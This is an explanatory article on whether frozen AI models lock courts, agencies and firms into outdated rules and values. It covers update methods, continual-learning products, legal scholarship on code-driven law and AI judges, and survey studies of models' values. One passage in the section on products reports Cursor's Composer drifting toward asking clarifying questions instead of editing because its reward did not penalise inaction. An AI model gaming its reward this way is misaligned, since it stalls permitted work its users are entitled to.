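# Institutional lock-in from AI models that do not learn after training

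## What is frozen in a deployed model, and what counts as lock-in

Institutional lock-in from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that courts, public agencies, lenders and firms that build their procedures on AI models will keep applying the rules, values and commercial preferences of the period in which developers trained those models, even after the conditions behind them have changed. The concern arises because most deployed models stop learning when training ends. Some writers expect such models to keep institutions from changing. Others think a model is far easier to change than an office full of people, and a few are interested in fixed models because an institution could use them to preserve its aims. People can easily misunderstand one another on this subject because a "frozen" model can be part of a system that changes daily, and "lock-in" can mean anything from an expensive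 software migration to a million years of unchanged values.

### Training, weights and the cutoff

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one influences the other. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes how training sets these weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them gradually until the network responds usefully to its input. Developers then adjust them further, using people's judgements of the model's answers, so that it behaves acceptably. The training text stops at some date, called the training cutoff, and does not cover later events.

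A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while it is in use after release, and which changes only when someone retrains or replaces it. For example, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. An adaptive model changes with use, either because its weights or its stored record of its users change as people work with it, or because its developer regularly retrains it on data from that work.

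Developers freeze models for technical, security and administrative reasons. The technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier knowledge when new training overwrites the weights that held it. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still afflicts modern language models. Freezing also protects a model from people with bad intentions, who could push it towards racism if it updated on every piece of feedback. The administrative reason matters most to institutions. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on updating models after release, points out that a released model accumulates test results, security reviews and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the approval no longer covers the model in use. The paper ranks this loss of certification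 above the cost of computing. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, makes a similar point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, saying that people trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today.

Freezing is only partly a defect that better engineering would remove. An agency that has paid for an audit of its model has a reason to keep the model unchanged, even if continual learning (the ability to take in new information without losing the old) worked perfectly.

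### Four routes by which a new law could reach the system

A system built on a model with fixed weights can still change. In an invented example, a state benefits office runs an eligibility assistant on a language model with a training cutoff of June 2025. Caseworkers enter an applicant's details and the assistant drafts a finding. When the office set it up, the law excluded anyone with more than $3,000 in savings. In January 2027 the legislature raises the limit to $10,000 and stops counting the income of adult children who live with the applicant. If nobody updates the assistant, it will keep drafting refusals for people with $5,000 in savings.

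The quickest remedy is a new instruction. Each session opens with standing text, written by the office or its supplier, that sets out the task and the rules. Someone adds the new limit to this text, and the assistant applies it that afternoon. The assistant applies the change about adult children only if someone adds that too, because the weights still reflect the old law on everything the text leaves out.

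Retrieval means giving a model current documents at the moment of use, without changing its weights. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web. In the benefits office, software would search a library of statutes and guidance and place the relevant passages beside the caseworker's question. Once a clerk has loaded the new act, the assistant can use both halves of it if the search finds the right passage, the old manual has been removed from the library, and the model's output follows the passage rather than the older rule in its weights.

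Retraining changes the weights of the existing model. The developer may adjust all of them or, more cheaply, add a small set of new weights on top of a frozen base, which Transformer compares to sticky notes in a cookbook. Whether the assistant then applies the new act depends on the training data. It would learn to do so from the text of the act and cases worked out under it, but retraining on the office's own archive of decisions would fix the old law more firmly in the weights, because nearly every decision in the archive applies the $3,000 limit.

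The office could also replace the model with a newer one. The newer model would reflect the act if the act passed before the model's training cutoff and the training data contain enough about it. Few web pages are likely to cover a change to one state's savings limit, and the data will still include years of pages about the old limit. Replacing the model would also introduce every other difference between the two models, including changes the office did not ask for.

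A caseworker might hear about the act on the radio, but every way of updating the assistant requires somebody to notice that the law has changed and respond. The office can usually write an instruction or load a document itself, while retraining or replacing the model tends to require the developer.

Researchers have run an experiment on something close to this problem. For *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) they took copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026, all later than the model's cutoff, and pulled out facts that had changed and facts that had not. They then tried to get the changed facts into the model without damaging the rest. Across this and their other tests they compared eight methods:

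- Methods that only rewrite the model's instructions fitted each new stage fast and did worse on later ones. One gained almost 40% on finance questions, then lost nearly all of it after a stage on biology.
- Methods that train the model to stay close to its own earlier version kept old knowledge well but struggled to drop outdated facts.
- Reinforcement learning, in which rewards for correct answers drive the changes to the weights, was best at updating facts, though noisy rewards upset it.

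The researchers call the failure to discard an outdated belief "catastrophic memorizing", and for a benefits office it is at least as serious as forgetting. The team used only one small model, so the ranking may not hold for larger models, and the eight methods did not include plain retrieval.

### Which products learn in late 2026

The weights of large general-purpose models are still frozen between updates. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of how such models work, developers update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each exchange with a user. The clearest exceptions come from Cursor, a code editor with its own AI models.

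Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson and Jain (2025) explain how users' reactions change the model's weights. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. The expected reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion below that level. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

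By March 2026 the company had extended the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report producing a new version as often as every five hours. At one point Composer began asking users clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward. An eligibility assistant trained this way might learn to keep asking applicants for more paperwork.

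These are the company's own figures, and even Composer is frozen for hours at a time. Cursor has made retraining very fast, but each version is still a fixed set of weights that has passed tests before users see it. Datawizz (2026), in a press release, offers a comparable service to companies with specialised language models, also with checks before each update. Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature in MVTec's industrial software for production lines that change. There is some evidence that continual learning helps in such settings. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years and found cost indicators more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. A factory learns fairly soon whether a machine broke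 down, whereas a benefits office may never learn that it wrongly refused someone who did not appeal.

The AI "memory" that most people encounter is a set of notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* traces ChatGPT's memory from April 2024, when users could ask it to save particular facts, to a background process that goes through past chats and writes a summary of the user. The process also revises the summary, for example by putting a note about a July trip to Singapore into the past tense once July is over. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the launch of the current version on 4 June 2026. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) explains that memory is separate from the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models, so switching one off does not affect the other.

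Claude works in much the same way. Anthropic gave all its users persistent memory in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. It stores this memory as a running summary and keeps a separate memory for each project. Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool that reads and writes files stored by their own applications.

Notes of this kind adapt the assistant only to the person or project they belong to. If one caseworker tells the assistant about the new savings limit, her later sessions may reflect it, while a colleague is still given the old limit of $3,000. Users also don't choose most of what is saved. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 volunteers, in which ChatGPT had created about 96% of the entries without being asked. Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that a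 summary built from a deleted chat can remain for another 30 days.

Models that rewrite their own weights as they run exist mainly in research. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module's weights change whenever it receives surprising input. Google's prototype Hope spreads learning over parts that change at different speeds, but Goodhart told IBM that Hope does not solve forgetting. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic shipped that year store text rather than changing the model's weights.

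### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a rule, value or market position persists because a system has made it difficult or impossible to change, even though the people affected would change it if they could. If the $3,000 limit lasts twenty years because voters and legislators are content with it, it is stable but not locked in. It becomes locked in if the legislature repeals it but the office keeps applying it because nobody can afford to rebuild the system around the assistant.

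Path dependence is a looser idea than lock-in. It means that early choices make some later choices easier than others. An office that has designed its forms and trained its staff around one assistant will find a similar assistant easier to adopt next time, but it can still choose a different one. Lock-in is the strict form, in which change is so hard that the old arrangement stays in place against the wishes of the people who live under it. Usage varies. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, connect path dependencies with the entrenchment of AI in social and technical systems, which is closer to lock-in as defined here.

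Dependence on one supplier is a separate issue. An office that cannot leave its supplier may still get the new savings limit the next morning if the supplier updates the system promptly. Another office may change suppliers every two years but copy the same outdated instructions into each new system.

Authors also use "lock-in" in a weak sense, where change is costly for years or decades, and a strong sense, where change is in effect impossible. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, deals with the strong sense. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argues that institutions built on such AI could pursue fixed values for millions of years. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if the feature's long-run state was notably uncertain before that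 time and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards.

The philosopher Toby Ord earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids that wording because it requires first deciding who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is hard when the system includes agents built to resist it. Forethought acknowledges in the essay that, as a result, its own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument. The definition also leaves out the wishes of those affected.

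*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" for both degrees. It first applies the word to ideas that reach a "dominant and persistent position", then defines it in a formal model as irreversible entrenchment. The paper's data on real chatbot use show drops in the diversity of what users write, which may bear on persistence but cannot establish that anything is irreversible. Evidence about courts, agencies and lenders has the same limit, and is nearly always evidence about the weak form. The benefits office's assistant, for example, might keep an old rule in use for years, but a legislature that cared enough could order the office to switch it off.

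Rules, values and incumbents are said to be at risk of lock-in. Rules, such as the savings limit, are the easiest to see. Values are harder to see. For example, if the training data come from years when officials treated a missing document as a sign of fraud, the assistant may treat it the same way in cases where no rule requires it. Incumbents are firms, products, technologies or groups that already hold a leading position, including the assistant's supplier.

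Whether a frozen model causes lock-in depends on what it is compared with. An adaptive model might follow a change in the law sooner, or it might learn from a caseload full of old decisions and become more likely to repeat them. A human bureaucracy also has habits and manuals that can slow change. If staff would have taken five years to absorb a new law, an assistant that takes two years to reflect it has not slowed the office down.

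The main positions are these:

- Frozen models stop legal rules from evolving through the handling of individual cases.
- Frozen models carry the social values of their training date into later decisions.
- Fixed models allow an institution to preserve its aims on purpose, possibly for a very long time.
- Models are easier to change than human bureaucracies, so relying on them loosens old rules.
- Models that learn from their users entrench beliefs more than frozen ones do, because they feed those beliefs back.
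- The people, documents and updates around a frozen model supply the adaptation that it lacks.
- Fixed models favour the firms, products and technologies that were already established when developers gathered the training data.

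## The case that frozen models stop legal rules from evolving

Legislatures change some rules by repealing them, as with the savings limit in the benefits example, but courts change many others gradually, as judges decide what a rule means for the facts of each case and those decisions add up. Several legal scholars argue that this process would slow or stop if software made many of these decisions. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, describes how that might happen in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019).

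Crootof wrote three years before ChatGPT's release, and she had in mind courts where people and software share the work. A program might assist a judge as a permanent law clerk would, or it might decide small disputes and leave appeals to a human. Her opening example is a reported Estonian project in which software would use documents uploaded by the parties to decide claims of up to €7,000, starting with contract disputes. She thinks her worry applies at least as strongly to courts with no human judge, but considers those unlikely in the near future.

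### How judges change a rule without repealing it

The argument starts from the common law, the rules that courts in countries such as England and the United States build up by following and extending their earlier decisions. When a new kind of problem arises, judges first draw an analogy to an older case and revise the rule later. Much of this happens in cases too minor to appear in textbooks, but enough of them together can change the law's direction.

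Judges interpret statutes in much the same way, as the example of the invented benefits office shows. Under the old law, the office counts the income of adult children who live with the applicant. An early ruling holds that a daughter who sleeps at her mother's flat four nights a week lives there. In the next case, a son keeps a room at home but spends most of the year on an oil rig, and the judge finds a reason to treat him differently. A few years later, another applicant's daughter has moved in to nurse him, and the judge decides that counting her wages would punish the family for doing work the state would otherwise pay for. By now "live with" means something closer to "share the costs of the household", although the legislature hasn't amended the statute and no single judge set out to change it.

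Judges change too. They learn new information and have new experiences. The judge in the nursing case, for example, may have looked after a parent herself. New judges also replace those who retire, die or change careers. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019), which Crootof draws on heavily, calls these changes "updating".

Crootof accepts that stability is part of what makes law legitimate, because people can plan around a predictable rule and think it fair when courts treat like cases alike. She objects that software would make the law more stable but less able to evolve, in a system that already favours precedent.

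### How software could hold a rule in place

Anyone who translates a rule into a program has to choose a reading of it. A programmer can change the code in minutes, but Crootof argues that the organisation around it is much slower to change. Officials get used to the program, earlier choices make some later ones more difficult, and groups lobby to keep a reading that benefits them. She thinks these pressures could make the software as hard to change as a statute. A new government might then find its policies blocked by what she calls a "technological deep state".

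The reading is also hard to see, which makes it hard to campaign against. People notice when a legislature amends a statute, but few know what choices went into a program, and those who use it every day may come to accept its limits as the natural way to do the job. Crootof borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who describes how American communities after 1948 reinforced racial segregation with highways, railway tracks and zoning rules, and how people later described the result as residents' choice.

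A further problem is that ordinary use does not update models trained on past data. Crootof's example is Amazon's program for reviewing CVs, which learned to penalise women because its training data reflected who had done well at the company before. A court could retrain its model regularly, but she expects courts to fall behind unless someone requires frequent updates and funds them separately. She does not expect human judges to correct the outdated results either, because courts would reserve overrides (human decisions that depart from the model's output) for exceptional cases, and unfair results become common when society changes. If the benefits tribunal's software counts the wages of every daughter who moves in to nurse a parent, a judge who sees that result each week has little reason to treat it as an exception.

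Crootof concedes that a society may bind itself on purpose, as states do when they accept constitutions and treaties that they know will be hard to amend. A society might use software to protect a rule for the same reason. But she worries about who makes that decision. Often it is a firm with a product to sell, and even an elected legislature that approved the design would be binding later voters as well as its own.

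Crootof's case is mostly an argument about how institutions tend to behave, supported by examples. She does not measure how fast a court's rules changed before and after it adopted software. Experimental evidence does support one step of her argument, that writing a rule as code requires choosing one interpretation of it.

### The speed-limit experiment

In an experiment reported in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2016), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked groups of programmers to automate the enforcement of New York speed limits. Speed limits seem like the easiest rules to automate, since enforcing them only requires comparing two numbers. One group had to code the letter of the law and another its intent.

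Crootof reports that, for the same driving scenarios, programs written to enforce the letter of the law issued 498.33 tickets on average, while those written to enforce its intent issued 1.50. The programmers had made different choices on questions that a posted speed limit doesn't settle: whether to ticket minor infractions, how much benefit of the doubt to give the driver for sensor error, whether a cluster of violations counted as one, and whether some minimum time had to pass between tickets.

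The number of tickets also varied widely within each group. The letter-of-the-law programs had a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically lie from the average) of 453.42, nearly as large as their average, so programmers coding the same rule with the same instruction evidently disagreed a great deal. In the intent group, the standard deviation was 5.68 around an average of 1.50. Since a program can't issue fewer than zero tickets, most of those programs probably issued hardly any while a few issued many more.

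Anyone who turns a rule into code settles on one interpretation of it, even when the rule is as plain as this one. A driver's record would depend heavily on which programmer wrote the code. Police officers make similar choices, but they make them again at each stop, and the next officer may choose differently.

The experiment can't show that an interpretation of the law lasts once it is in the code, because it compared programs with one another and did not follow an agency over several years to see whether anyone rewrote them. It is also weak evidence about language models, which don't need the explicit thresholds that the programmers had to write. An agency could give a model the text of the traffic law, tell it to follow the intent, and later switch it to the letter of the law by changing one sentence of its instructions. Researchers could test whether different models would interpret the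 intent the same way by repeating the experiment with models in place of programmers. If the interpretations varied as widely as the programmers' did, the choice of model would matter as much as the choice of programmer did.

### Freezing the future, scaling the past

*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) gives a more theoretical account of what the programmers were doing. Hildebrandt, who works on law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, starts from the fact that the law consists of text. Words such as "reasonable" have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an open texture, meaning that how they apply to new circumstances remains unsettled. The parties can argue about it, and an independent court then decides and gives its reasons. Hildebrandt regards this openness as an advantage of written law because it lets courts adapt a rule to events its drafters never thought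 of.

A programmer cannot leave the matter open in this way, because code needs definite conditions and consequences. The programmer therefore has to interpret the rule when writing the program. In Hildebrandt's words, code-driven law folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke". Such law scales the past, because it rests on insights from earlier decisions and cannot go beyond them. It also freezes the future, because it does not provide for circumstances that the programmers failed to anticipate, and although they can keep adding exceptions, the list will always lag behind events.

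She thinks connecting the code to machine learning doesn't solve this. Her example is a car insurance contract that raises the premium when the car detects a certain level of fatigue in the driver. The detector may keep learning from new data, but someone still set the fatigue level and the penalty in advance, and the detector can only be trained on data from the past.

This argument applies only partly to language models. Hildebrandt limits the chapter to legal norms written as computer code and leaves aside what she calls data-driven law, such as software that predicts judgments. Language models fall mostly on the data-driven side. A model can apply the word "reasonable" as it stands to facts that no programmer listed, so the charge of freezing the future is much weaker against it. The charge of scaling the past remains, since the model's weights come from text written before the training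 cutoff. In a later position paper, Hildebrandt extends her concern to courts, law firms, agencies and legislatures that depend on systems that extrapolate from past data.

In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, McBride develops part of that extension. A model can influence the law even when the judge still makes the decision. A search tool affects which cases the judge reads, and a system that writes the first draft is bound to affect the final one. McBride calls this an "effect on legal effect". She also observes that training data contain no hierarchy, so a model has no built-in ranking of which legal principles override others. Retrieval can reduce this problem if the institution also specifies which sources take priority.

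### Whether a frozen model can take part in the chain

A model with frozen weights can still respond to a new argument. If the lawyer for the man whose daughter nursed him argues the case well, a language model could rule in his favour even if nothing in its training covered the point. If the tribunal then publishes the ruling and adds it to the library the model searches, the next family can rely on it. Legal rules can therefore change through a series of small reinterpretations in published rulings while the weights stay the same.

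The rules would stop evolving if the tribunal did not treat the model's rulings as precedents, which is quite likely for a system meant to clear a backlog of small claims. They could also stop evolving because one model had replaced many judges. One judge in forty might see the carer's case differently and write an unusual ruling that others later adopt, whereas a single model would tend to respond to the same argument in the same way in every courtroom. Appeals might not help much if the model that hears them closely resembles the one that made the decision.

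Re and Solow-Niederman think that using AI would also change what people want from a court. They distinguish equitable justice, which gives weight to discretionary moral judgement, from codified justice, which favours standardisation. A review on Jotwell, a site where academics discuss recent legal scholarship, describes codified justice as the routine application of standard procedures to a set of facts, and notes that Re and Solow-Niederman do not claim it is new. AI suits codified justice because software is cheap and at least looks impartial. Re and Solow-Niederman expect that as courts use more AI, lawyers and the public will value standardisation more, which will make AI more attractive.

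As part of this argument, Re and Solow-Niederman worry that AI adjudicators "could be fundamentally unchanging" through events that human judges react to, individually or as new judges replace old ones. The claim is strongest for a model that works only from its training data, and weaker for one that receives current law and arguments with each case. The shift in values is harder to fix by updating what the model receives. That shift may not count as lock-in either, since a public that had come to prefer codified justice might no longer want a judge to make an exception for the carer. Re and Solow-Niederman would prefer government to take a larger part in shaping the market for AI justice before such preferences settle.

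### Replacing the judge every three years

The main reply is *Chief Justice Robots*, in which the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes to evaluate software by the judicial opinions it writes, regardless of how it produces them. Evaluators would compare opinions by human judges and by software without knowing which were which. Volokh calls this the Henry Test, after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. If the evaluators found the software's opinions at least as persuasive as the human judges' opinions, Volokh would accept the software as a judge, even one that develops the law.

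AI judges were a thought experiment in 2019, but lawyers now debate them as a practical matter. Kieffaber (2025) likens the arrival of ChatGPT to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. Much of the legal writing from 2025 and 2026 still rejects AI judges, on the ground that judging is the work of reaching and justifying a decision, and that a text can resemble an opinion even if no one has done that work. McBride likewise warns against treating step-by-step output as evidence of legal reasoning.

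That objection matters for legitimacy, but less for lock-in. If a model's ruling on the carer persuades later courts, the law has changed, whatever happened inside the model. The Henry Test has a different weakness as a test for lock-in because it compares opinions at only one date. A model might win the contest in 2027 and still give much the same answers in 2035, after the evaluators had changed their minds.

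Volokh's remedy is to replace AI judges every three years, rerunning the test on the versions then available. He accepts that AI judges may be worse than human ones at absorbing changes in legal values, but the evaluators would absorb those changes and choose a model to match. He suggests that this could make courts more responsive, because influential human judges often keep the values they formed during their education decades earlier. To stop the law from changing abruptly with public opinion, he would give the evaluators staggered eighteen-year terms, so that each would help choose about six successive models.

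Crootof's and Volokh's positions are closer than their titles suggest. She asks for compulsory updates and planned obsolescence, and cites his three-year proposal in a footnote. A court that followed his proposal would replace its models more often than most courts replace their human judges, and a fixed replacement date would make it harder for inertia or lobbying to cause delay. Her remaining objection would mainly be a doubt that anyone would fund and enforce the schedule.

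Even a court that kept to the schedule would have to decide who chooses the new model. Volokh considers presidents and senators, voters, and experts whom the voters elect. He wants their test cases to include routine disputes as well as ideological ones, but no test could cover every small doctrine that a court has built up. The meaning of "live with" might change in April because the new model happened to interpret it differently, and no ruling would explain why an applicant who would have lost in March now wins. The rule would change rather than stay locked in, but not through the reasoned evolution that Crootof wants to protect. An ordinary agency is unlikely to convene a panel of elected experts and would probably take the version its supplier offered.

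Fewer people may also be able to choose well. Volokh acknowledges that relying on AI judges could leave far fewer people who know the law, although he expects enough scholars and activists to remain.

The new model's training data pose a harder problem, because its predecessor may have written many of the recent decisions. Suppose that the benefits tribunal decides 1,000 appeals a year, that a model takes over 90% of them in January 2027, and that each replacement trains on the previous ten years of rulings. The share of those rulings written by earlier models would grow as follows:

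| Replacement | Rulings by human judges | Rulings by earlier models | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 7,300 | 2,700 | 27% |
| January 2033 | 4,600 | 5,400 | 54% |
| January 2036 | 1,900 | 8,100 | 81% |

By 2036 the tribunal would have replaced its model three times, and each new model would have learned more of the law from earlier models' rulings. If the first model interpreted "live with" strictly, later models would be trained on thousands of strict rulings and few others. Evaluators could reject a model whose rulings they disliked, but this would help little if every alternative had been trained on the same archive.

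Human judges also learn from their predecessors' opinions, but they draw on experience from outside the law as well. A new general-purpose model would too, to some extent, because its training text includes newspapers, books and arguments written since the previous model was trained. How far this newer text would outweigh the archive of past opinions is an empirical question, and the answer would depend on what the developer chose to train on.

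A court could limit the problem by giving more weight in training to rulings that humans wrote. Volokh suggests that governments encourage several competing designs, mainly to protect against hacking and error. If the designs really differed, this would also restore some of the variety of a human bench. The tribunal could also send a random share of appeals to human judges, so that each new model had fresh human rulings to learn from. At 10% of appeals, as in the example, humans would write 100 rulings a year, but perhaps only two or three would involve a daughter who had moved in to nurse a parent.

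## The case that frozen models hold social values at their training date

Several researchers argue that language models pick up social attitudes from their training text and keep applying them after society's attitudes have changed. In this debate, a model's "values" are just the pattern in its answers to questions about what is right, acceptable or normal. A model trained on a benefits tribunal's archive, for example, would learn the meaning of "live with", but also which applicants officials tended to believe and what kind of household they thought of as normal. Legislatures don't enact or repeal these attitudes, so no repeal date shows when they became outdated.

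### From value-lock to frozen moments

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) named this risk "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They note that social movements try to change how people talk as part of changing what they think. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner, and went back to earlier incidents and connected them with the new ones. A model trained on Wikipedia before the movement would have learned a different account of the same past, and products built on it would keep repeating that account.

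Bender and colleagues doubted that newer data would fully solve the problem. News outlets often ignore peaceful protest, so some movements leave little text behind. Training a large model also cost so much that even large companies probably couldn't retrain often enough to keep up. The cost argument is weaker now, since developers update their models every few weeks or months. But Bender and colleagues also said that a cheaper, partial update would need people to choose suitable texts and check that the model had learned the new way of speaking, and cheaper computing doesn't remove that need.

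Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) raised a similar worry slightly earlier in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, drawing on the philosophy of technology. They argue that any widely used technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, so it can't be value-neutral. The concern is greater for AI because it makes decisions, which lets designers build a richer set of values into it than into a simple tool. When AI learns from records of past injustice, it can prolong the effects of that injustice and obscure their origin.

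*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) draws on both papers and borrows the phrase "frozen moments" from the theorist Donna Haraway. In one of its invented examples, a user asks what a family is and the model describes a man and a woman who marry and have children. An eligibility assistant with that picture of a family might keep asking unmarried parents for extra proof that they share a household, even if the statute treats them the same as married parents. Weidinger and colleagues want developers to keep updating such models. They make an exception for a model meant to represent one community at one time, which some institutions might want.

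The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that a model reproduces the norms of its training data. The other is that its wide use makes those norms harder to change. A model could reproduce the attitudes of 2015 perfectly without making them harder to change if few people used it or took notice of its output.

### Putting a date on a model's answers

In 2021, the main evidence about how training dates affect models came from an experiment by Lazaridou and others, which Weidinger and colleagues cite. Models did worse on text written outside the period of their training data. Making them larger didn't solve this, but training them on newer text helped. However, the experiment measured how well models predicted words, and new names and events can make words harder to predict even if attitudes stay the same. Researchers have since asked models survey questions and compared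 their answers with those people gave in known years.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 75 questions that appear in three successive rounds of the World Values Survey, a survey of people in many countries about religion, politics and ethics. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the newest round best. The comparison covered only a handful of countries whose opinions the models already matched well. Liu and colleagues suggest that models fit recent opinion better because present-day people rate their answers during later training, and because more internet text comes from recent years.

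They also tested three generations of OpenAI's models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the newest German survey, GPT-3.5 scored 0.80, GPT-4 scored 0.85 and GPT-5 scored 0.88. For China the scores were 0.78, 0.82 and 0.83. The improvement could mean that each generation had more up-to-date values, or only that each was better at answering survey questions. Separating these explanations would require comparing each generation with several rounds of the survey, but the researchers compared all three with the same round.

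In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had four 2026 models estimate how people in 40 countries would answer. This tests a model's picture of a society more than its own stance. An institution can depend on either. For example, a tribunal that asks a model what a reasonable parent would do is partly asking what people currently think.

The researchers reduced the answers to a position on a map with two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to tolerance, gender equality and self-expression. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers fell fairly near that country's newest survey result. Their average errors were between 0.15 and 0.24, while the average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. The researchers then worked out which survey each answer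 fitted best, and how much of the change between surveys the models reproduced when the prompt named the year.

| Model | Countries where the newest survey fitted best | Average years behind the newest survey | Share of real change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 | 56% |

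The last column gives the median for ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, and the other columns cover the 36 countries that moved measurably. The lag is measured back from the newest survey, which in many countries took place around 2018. A model seven years behind a 2018 survey would describe 2011, so an office using it in 2026 would have a description of society that was fifteen years old.

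These averages probably overstate the lag. Random errors can place an answer closest to an old survey but not to one that hasn't been carried out yet, so they only push the average back in time. Claude's 36% is not far above what choosing a survey at random would produce, since each country had only three or four surveys.

The direction of the errors doesn't entirely fit the value-lock argument either. Bender and colleagues feared that models would preserve older and less inclusive views. But Claude, GPT and Qwen all placed countries further towards tolerance and self-expression than the surveys did, while Claude, GPT and Gemini placed them slightly too far towards tradition on the other scale. Values in six of the countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, reversed direction during the period. Across these six countries, the four models reproduced both the reversal and at least half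 of the movement in only four of 24 cases.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on individual survey questions. It collected 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question in an older and a newer year, and had the models predict the percentages for both. In France, for instance, 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that "we worry too much about the future of the environment" and too little about prices and jobs, but only 17.4% agreed in 2020. If a model tracked such a change, its prediction for each year would be closer to that year's result than to the other's.

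Among pairs where opinion had shifted, the models did this only 9–15% of the time. In 80–87% of the pairs, both predictions were closest to the same year's result. Saha and colleagues had removed the quarter of question-and-country combinations that each model had the least information about, so a lack of information about the country is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 80–87% figure combines cases where both predictions matched the older year with cases where both matched the newer one, so it shows that the models' predictions are static but not that they are out of date.

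Their data also show how a model could obscure a change it had learned about. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule was a very bad way to govern fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" remained the most common answer. A model that always gave the most common answer would give the same answer for both years. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that a system that always chooses the most likely wording can make the most common view the only one its users see.

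More direct evidence that the training text matters comes from Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025). In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, they compared models' political leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the leanings of their training text and with surveys. The models strongly reflected the text, and the researchers found no strong correlation with surveyed opinion. Models therefore seem to reproduce the norms of their data, but as far as anyone can check against surveys, the result is closer to a rough approximation of 2010s values than to a precise record of values at the training cutoff.

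### Whether use of the models slows change

Weidinger and colleagues describe a possible loop in which a model repeats a norm, people adopt its wording, and their writing becomes training data for the next model. They don't measure this. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, have since modeled mathematically how people and AI influence each other, and highlight the risk of lock-in when the AI does not adapt.

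An institution can slow social change without persuading anyone. If the eligibility assistant scrutinizes claims from unmarried parents more closely, those claims will take longer whatever the caseworkers think about marriage. Public opinion could keep moving while the decisions stayed the same. This version of the argument should be easier to test, because researchers could give the same claims to a frozen assistant and to caseworkers every year and see whether their decisions diverged. The survey studies can't be used to test this because none of them follows an institution's decisions.

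In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to simulate the loop between people and AI over nine centuries. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each century, they trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and another with 70 billion on that century's text, which gave them 18 historical models to stand in for the people of the past. To compare the values of two models, they put 5,104 questions to each and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers.

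ProgressGym uses these stand-ins to set three tasks for an AI model:

- PG-Follow presents the preferences of each century in turn and measures how closely the AI model keeps up with them.
- PG-Predict presents the same preferences but gives more credit for resembling the centuries still to come.
- PG-Coevolve lets the influence run both ways. The AI model learns from the stand-in for people, and the stand-in then trains on the AI model's answers as it moves into the next century. The score depends on how closely the stand-in, after this influence, resembles later centuries.

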